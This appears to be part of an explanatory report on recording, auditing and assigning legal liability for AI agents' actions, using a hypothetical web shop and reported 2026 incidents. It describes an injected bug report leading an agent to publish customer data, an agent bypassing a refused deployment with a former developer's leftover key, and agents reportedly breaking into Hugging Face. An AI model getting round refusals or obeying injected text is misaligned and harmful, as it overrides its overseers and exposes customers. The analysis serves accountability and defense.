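Deleting a customer's data from a hash chain would break the chain, so the shop can store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain. When the customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the text, and the chain still verifies. The shop should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise anyone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

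How much to save depends on what the agent can do. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a higher standard of evidence for agents that can move money, change records or reach live systems than for one that summarises public documents. The shop could save everything for tasks that touch the customer table and only the short fields for tasks that never leave the sandbox. How long to keep the records is harder to decide, because outsiders sometimes report an incident months after it happened. Keeping the short fields for two years and the full text for six months would be a reasonable compromise, though some old incidents would go unexplained.

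### What an outside auditor can test

An auditor can read the shop's policies, but a policy requiring approval for every deployment doesn't show that every deployment was approved. She can test the controls by sending forbidden commands from the agent's account and checking that the database refuses them. She can also match past deployments to their approvals, starting from the deployment system's own list because the agent's log may be missing some. She will then find the deployment that the agent made with a former developer's key, because no approval matches it.

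Sampling can miss rare failures. At 40 deployments a day, the shop makes 3,600 in 90 days. If 36 of them lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 45 percent of the time. If both systems use the same identifiers, a short program can compare the full lists of deployments and approvals instead.

Even when an approval matches, the developer may have clicked without reading. The auditor could test this by submitting a few harmless deployments with an obvious fault, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and counting how many the developers stop. For agents in training and testing, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want independent auditors to assess an operator's controls, monitoring and methods of detecting incidents.

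Findings stay valid for very different lengths of time:

| Finding | What it rests on | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployment from July to September had an approval | Complete lists from two systems | Permanently for those months, but it says little about October |
| The database refused 20 forbidden commands | The account's permissions | Until somebody changes the permissions |
| The agent ignored 300 malicious reports | The model version, the instructions, the tools and the attacks used | Until any of these changes |
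| Staff stopped the agent within five minutes in a drill | The people on duty and their access | Until the staff or the systems change |

Accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report, which American firms commonly use to assure customers about their security. A Type 1 report covers how controls are designed at one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. Type 2 is more informative about approvals, but neither type can guarantee how a model introduced after the audit will behave. It therefore makes most sense to audit the controls and records annually and to test the agent again whenever its model changes.

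Auditors also depend on what the company shows them, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated OpenAI's July incident. The National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protection for the findings. This is ordinary legal advice, but if every company follows it, outsiders will learn less from each incident. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, who also spoke at the NIST workshop, found that current documentation of AI incidents relies on second-hand accounts, and she recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure.

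### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest logging duty. Systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The shop's maintenance agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The logging article doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against alteration, and most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

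In the United States, outside audit of the largest AI developers is so far mostly a promise. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). State legislators have also taken up auditing, in SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. The 2025 text of the Californian bill would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would allow the public to report their misconduct. Enrolment may keep out the worst auditors, but it doesn't determine what an audit of an agent has to test.

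Federal officials are asking for incident reports sooner than for audits. After Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill for a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents but have no regulatory role. The board would still depend on the records operators had kept.

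## Who answers for what an agent does

Good records can show that the shop's agent published the customer list, when it did so and what it had read beforehand, but not who owes the customers an explanation or money. The agent can't owe them anything because, as Dickinson Wright points out, nobody can sue, fine or jail it. That leaves the people and companies around it, each of whom controlled something different.

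| Party | In the shop | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that rents out the model | Training, built-in safeguards, the timing of new versions | Some injected texts will work and some refusals will be worked around, but not in which shop |
| Tool supplier | The courier, the maker of the PDF package | Its own code and tool descriptions | A flaw could reach every agent that uses the tool |
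| Deployer | The shop's owner and managers | The agent's data, tools and permissions, and whether a person approves its actions | Strangers write the bug reports, and the agent can read every customer's address |
| User | The developer who assigns a report | The wording and scope of one task | Little beyond that task |
| Reviewer | The developer who approves a release | One yes-or-no decision | Whatever the approval request displays |
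| Injured outsider | A customer | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

These roles can overlap. In a small shop, one person may assign the report and approve the release. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had no other company to share the blame with. The shop and its model developer are separate companies with a contract between them, a more common and more difficult situation.

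### One incident with an attacker, one without

Suppose that, in the attack where a stranger's bug report gets the customer list published, a developer approves the release after seeing only "Deploy version 212?" The attacker is the clearest wrongdoer because he intended this result and wrote the text that caused it, but he is anonymous, so the customers probably can't collect anything from him. The shop made the attack possible by giving an agent that reads strangers' text access to the whole customer table. The model developer influenced how likely the model was to obey the text, but didn't know that this shop had connected it to customer records. The developer who approved the release had the last chance to stop it, but had very little information about it.

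In the case without an attacker, the agent gets round a refused deployment by using a former developer's key. Suppose the fix it deploys has a bug that charges 400 customers $60 twice, overcharging them by $24,000 before anyone notices on Monday. The shop had left the key working, and the model developer had trained a model that treated a refusal as an obstacle. The shop could not have changed that tendency with any setting, but it could have made it harmless here by cancelling the key. The reviewer had no part in this incident, because the agent bypassed her.

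### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

Blame is a moral judgement that somebody acted badly, and it normally requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to accept a penalty, and some forms of it need no fault. A duty to explain falls on whoever has the facts, and a duty to repair is an obligation to put things right. If people confuse these, they may conclude that because nobody is to blame, nobody owes customers anything.

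| | The published customer list | The deployment with the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Mostly the attacker, partly the shop for the access it gave the agent | The shop for the forgotten key, and the model developer if its training rewarded getting round refusals |
| Liability | The attacker if anyone finds him, and probably the shop | The shop, at least for the double payments |
| Duty to explain | The shop, and the model developer for the model's part | The same two, though only the developer can examine the training |
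| Duty to repair | The shop removes the file and warns its customers | The shop refunds the money and cancels the key, and the developer corrects the model for all its customers |

Somebody who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain. If the courier's tool worked properly but its log holds the only record of what the agent requested, the shop needs the courier to hand over that record.

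### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could know the relevant facts and choose freely how to act on them.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict everything it will do, so they lack this control over some of its actions.
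3. They are therefore not responsible for those actions.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody responsible for them, although people would ordinarily expect to find somebody.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that keep learning in use, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The shop's model keeps the same weights until its provider replaces it, but nobody wrote or predicted its individual steps, so premise 2 still seems to apply.

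Critics mostly object to the step from premise 2 to premise 3. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that a commander has no control over the harm an autonomous weapon does, and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Similarly, the shop's owner can't choose the agent's commands, but she decides whether to use an agent and what it can access. Someone who lets a dog that bites run loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though they couldn't predict whom.

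Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, so that people can still demand answers or better conduct where blame doesn't quite fit. This is true, but Matthias could reply that it doesn't address his claim, which was about who is responsible for a particular act. A customer who wants to know whose fault it was may not be satisfied with a thorough explanation.

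Himmelreich's reply is stronger, though it depends on what the person in command could know. A shop that connected an agent to its database in early 2023 might have been honestly surprised by an injected bug report. After years of published attack rates, and after the incidents of 2026, ignorance is a poor excuse. The remaining gap covers cases where everybody took reasonable care and something went wrong anyway, or where many people each made a small mistake. Such cases also arise in ordinary accidents. If a tyre bursts on a well-maintained lorry and the lorry damages a fence, the driver isn't to blame, but the fence's owner can still expect somebody's insurance to pay.

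### Why reviewers get the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by making a person absorb the blame. Elish discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the automation handed control back to the pilots at a critical moment.

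A later part of the Uber case fits her description well. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had relied on one person to stay alert through uneventful hours.

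The developer who approved version 212 could easily become the shop's crumple zone. The log shows her name and when she clicked, while the decision to give the agent the whole customer table may have been made in a meeting nobody remembers. Approval fatigue makes her mistake likely, and the managers who set up 40 approvals a day could have known that. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, president of METR, said that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

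The employee still deserves some blame if the request showed a new file with 50,000 email addresses and she approved it without reading it. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same screen and the same time would have stopped the release. Employers are generally legally responsible for their staff's carelessness at work, so the customers would claim compensation from the shop, but she could still lose her job.

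### Negligence

A customer who sues the shop for negligence has to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. Courts generally look at whether the defendant could foresee that kind of harm, so she doesn't have to show that the shop could have predicted the agent's exact command. Matthias's second premise therefore matters less in court than in philosophy.

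Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have publicly said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may get hurt. These statements are strong evidence that the companies could foresee such harm. The shop also wouldn't necessarily escape liability because an attacker played a part in the address export. Leaving hotel room keys on an unattended desk is careless because of the risk of theft, so a theft wouldn't necessarily excuse the hotel.

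Reasonable care is harder to define. A well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. Suppose narrower credentials for each task would cost the shop $3,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 leak from 4 to 2 percent. The precaution would save an expected 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out was careless. But nobody has a reliable value for *P* in an ordinary shop, so a court would probably rely on what experts recommend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.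 That advice isn't binding, but a customer's lawyer would certainly quote it.

Causation is hard to prove because the agent might behave differently if the shop ran it again. The shop's records help, but a customer has to obtain them first. Courts also often refuse compensation in negligence for a purely financial loss. The customers who paid twice would do better to rely on their contract with the shop, which gives the shop no right to the second payment.

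### Agency law

In agency law, a principal authorises an agent to act on its behalf and can be bound by what the agent does within that authority. An employer can also be liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, but usually not if the employee was pursuing personal business.

The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it rather than as a legal agent. The firm thinks this hurts companies that deploy AI agents, because they can't claim that an agent acted on its own. That seems right for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a binding contract that no person reviewed. If a shop's agent clicks "I agree" on a paid PDF service, the shop will probably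 have to pay.

When an agent accidentally harms an outsider, the instrument view helps the victim less than the firm suggests. An employer is automatically liable only when an employee has committed a wrong, and a tool can't commit one, so the victim has to prove that the shop itself was negligent.

Courts have said little about this so far, and a Baker McKenzie (2026) partner observed in July that cases involving AI agents remain limited. The closest decision concerns a chatbot that only answered questions. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal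 court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software was the employers' agent and could itself be liable for discrimination, but the alleged agent was the company, not its software. Neither case involved software that harmed a stranger by taking an action nobody had requested.

A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would require AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the bill targets assistants that work for a platform at their user's expense. The duty would not protect outsiders, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's server to finish its user's task is still loyal to that user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counts liability among the bill's open questions, including what happens if an agent exceeds its authority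 through an error or somebody manipulates it with injected text.

### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer she has no contract with. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot whose conversations allegedly contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists this as a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court did not decide whether the maker was liable.

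A defect is also hard to define when a model's behavior varies. A model that obeys one malicious report in 200 may be the safest on the market and still put the shop's customers at risk. American law often requires the plaintiff to show that a safer design was available, which here means comparing the model with one the developer could have trained.

EU Directive 2024/2853 counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. The directive's preamble says a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed the product with the ability to behave unexpectedly. If a defect and an attacker both contribute to the harm, the attacker's part doesn't reduce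 the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Updates under the manufacturer's control can create new liability. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely.

Even so, neither of the shop's incidents fits the directive well. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Published addresses and double payments are not covered, so the customers would turn to data protection law and to their contracts. The directive would be much more useful to people whose family photographs an agent had deleted. The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

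### Computer-misuse law and intent

Hacking laws apply easily to the attacker, who knowingly made the shop's computers hand over data he had no permission to see. It hardly matters that he did it with a bug report. The laws are poorly suited to actions that nobody told an agent to take. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and allows victims to sue if they lose at least $5,000. If the key the shop's agent found had opened the courier's system, the courier might easily have lost that much, but the shop never intended the access and may not have known about it.

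A lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face may show how far such a law extends. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the main allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, in breach of section 502 of California's Penal Code.

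The difficult question is what "knowingly" requires. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board and forbidden internet access weeks earlier, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face. The claim will probably fail if a court requires knowledge of that particular break-in, but it is much stronger if ignoring clear warnings is enough.

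LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. Section 502 gives a claim to the owner of the computer, and California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had indicated it wouldn't take legal action. LASST says it wasn't hacked itself, so it relies on the state's unfair competition law. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* describes LASST's claimed harm as the resources it diverted to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's has some chance. LASST wants changes to OpenAI's development practices and a court order against unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and is fighting it.

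Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of intent. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

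### California's AB 316

LASST also relies on a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Assembly Bill 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Legislators passed AB 316 as a precaution. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the defence the bill bars, and gave Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text meets much of this objection by letting defendants raise every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was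 at fault.

The law therefore does less than its supporters sometimes imply. In the old-key case, neither the shop nor the model developer could defend itself in court by saying that the agent acted alone. But each could still blame the other, and the model developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a forgotten key in a particular shop. The customers would still have to prove carelessness or some other ground for liability. The law also stops OpenAI from using the defence that its agents acted by themselves, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had the knowledge section 502 requires.

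The rule does help a plaintiff in one practical way. Without it, a court might treat the agent as an independent actor whose decision broke the causal chain between the company's carelessness and the harm, as courts sometimes do with a third person's deliberate act. The rule removes that argument, so the dispute is about what people did.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close the gap in federal hacking law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a company operating an agent would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A company developing an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed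 to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

Existing federal law punishes reckless damage only where somebody intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The bill would let the operator's decision to run the agent replace that intention. It would then matter a great deal who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's summary it is the agent, which is odd, since recklessness means ignoring a known risk and courts have no practice in finding that in software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley speaks of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That version is easier to apply, because a court can look at what the operator knew about how its agent behaved and about its old keys.

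The test for developers would depend almost entirely on the safeguards. Leading developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. The words "reason to know" are useful because without them a developer could reduce its legal risk by testing less. However, the bill is about hacking, so it would probably not cover the published customer list, because the agent exported and deployed the list using permissions the shop had given it.

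The bill isn't law. Hawley's office announced it on 1 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Murphy's party will control both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump opposes most AI regulation and can veto a bill, and Hawley is at odds with much of his own party, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) expects a difficult fight, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI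 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### "Solely responsible"

Contracts can shift the cost of an agent's mistakes to the customer before any court gets involved. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

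Such a term binds only the shop and the model developer. The shop's customers never agreed to it, so they can still sue either company. But if the shop pays them, it may be unable to recover the money from the developer. If the developer's new version started working around refusals without warning, the shop would pay for harm caused by a change that it didn't make and couldn't inspect.

Developers have a reasonable argument for some version of the contract term that makes customers responsible for everything an agent does. They can't see what a customer connects to the model, and a shop that gives an agent its whole database shouldn't be able to make somebody else pay for the damage. But that argument supports making the shop responsible only for its own settings. Larger customers may be able to negotiate this narrower version, while a web shop usually has to accept the developer's terms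 or go without the model.

In the United States, courts usually enforce contract terms that limit liability between businesses, with exceptions for serious misconduct. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed restricting such terms in the *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill with separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The EU's Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, but a business such as a shop doesn't count as an injured person.

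### Who should carry the cost

Hawley supports liability because he predicts that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training if they had to pay for the harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that his earlier bills would set American AI and the economy back. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on whether the rule makes the right company take the right precaution.

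Return to the shop's 4 percent yearly chance of a $500,000 leak, an expected loss of $20,000. Suppose the shop can halve the chance by spending $3,000 on narrower credentials. The developer can also halve it with better training, at a cost of $1,000 for each customer. If both do so, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected loss to $5,000. Including the $4,000 for precautions, the total cost is $9,000, the lowest possible. If each company does only what saves it money, different rules lead to different results:

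| Who pays for a leak | Shop's precaution | Developer's precaution | Total yearly cost | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | No | Yes | $11,000 | The developer |
| Only the shop | Yes | No | $13,000 | The shop |
| Each pays half | No | Yes | $11,000 | Both |
| Whoever was careless | Yes | Yes | $9,000 | The customers |
| The shop, which can recover from a careless developer | Yes | Yes | $9,000 | The shop |

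If only the developer pays, the shop has no financial reason to limit its agent. The developer might respond by restricting what every customer can do, because it can't tell the careful shops from the careless ones. If only the shop pays, as a "solely responsible" term nearly ensures, the developer saves its $1,000 and the leak is twice as likely as it needs to be. Splitting the bill in half weakens both incentives. Once the developer has improved its training, the shop's precaution would prevent $5,000 of expected loss, but the shop would save only $2,500 of that, so it has no financial reason to spend $3,000 on the precaution.

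Making each company pay only if it was careless gets both to take precautions. But when a leak happens despite everyone's care, it leaves the loss with the customers, who had the least control. The last rule avoids this by making the shop compensate its customers whoever was at fault, since it chose to use an agent and is the company they have a relationship with. The shop can then recover the money from the developer if the developer was careless. This seems the best arrangement for a case like the shop's, but it works only if the contract doesn't remove the shop's claim against the developer.

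The figures are invented, and different ones might change how the rules rank. The calculation also assumes that a court can recognise careless training, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can examine it. Disclosure duties for developers would make that assumption more realistic. Some developers are also out of legal reach, for example if the shop runs a downloadable model from a foreign company that it has no contract with. The case for letting victims claim directly from the developer is stronger when, like Hugging Face, they had no prior relationship with anyone in the chain. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make such suits easier, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

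A small shop may also be unable to pay. If 50,000 customers each had a valid claim for $10, the shop would owe $500,000, and if it didn't have that much money, it would go bankrupt and leave most of them with nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more work on combining different approaches to liability, and compulsory insurance is an obvious one to add. Before setting a premium, an insurer that had to cover such a leak would want to know whether the agent needs to read the whole customer table.
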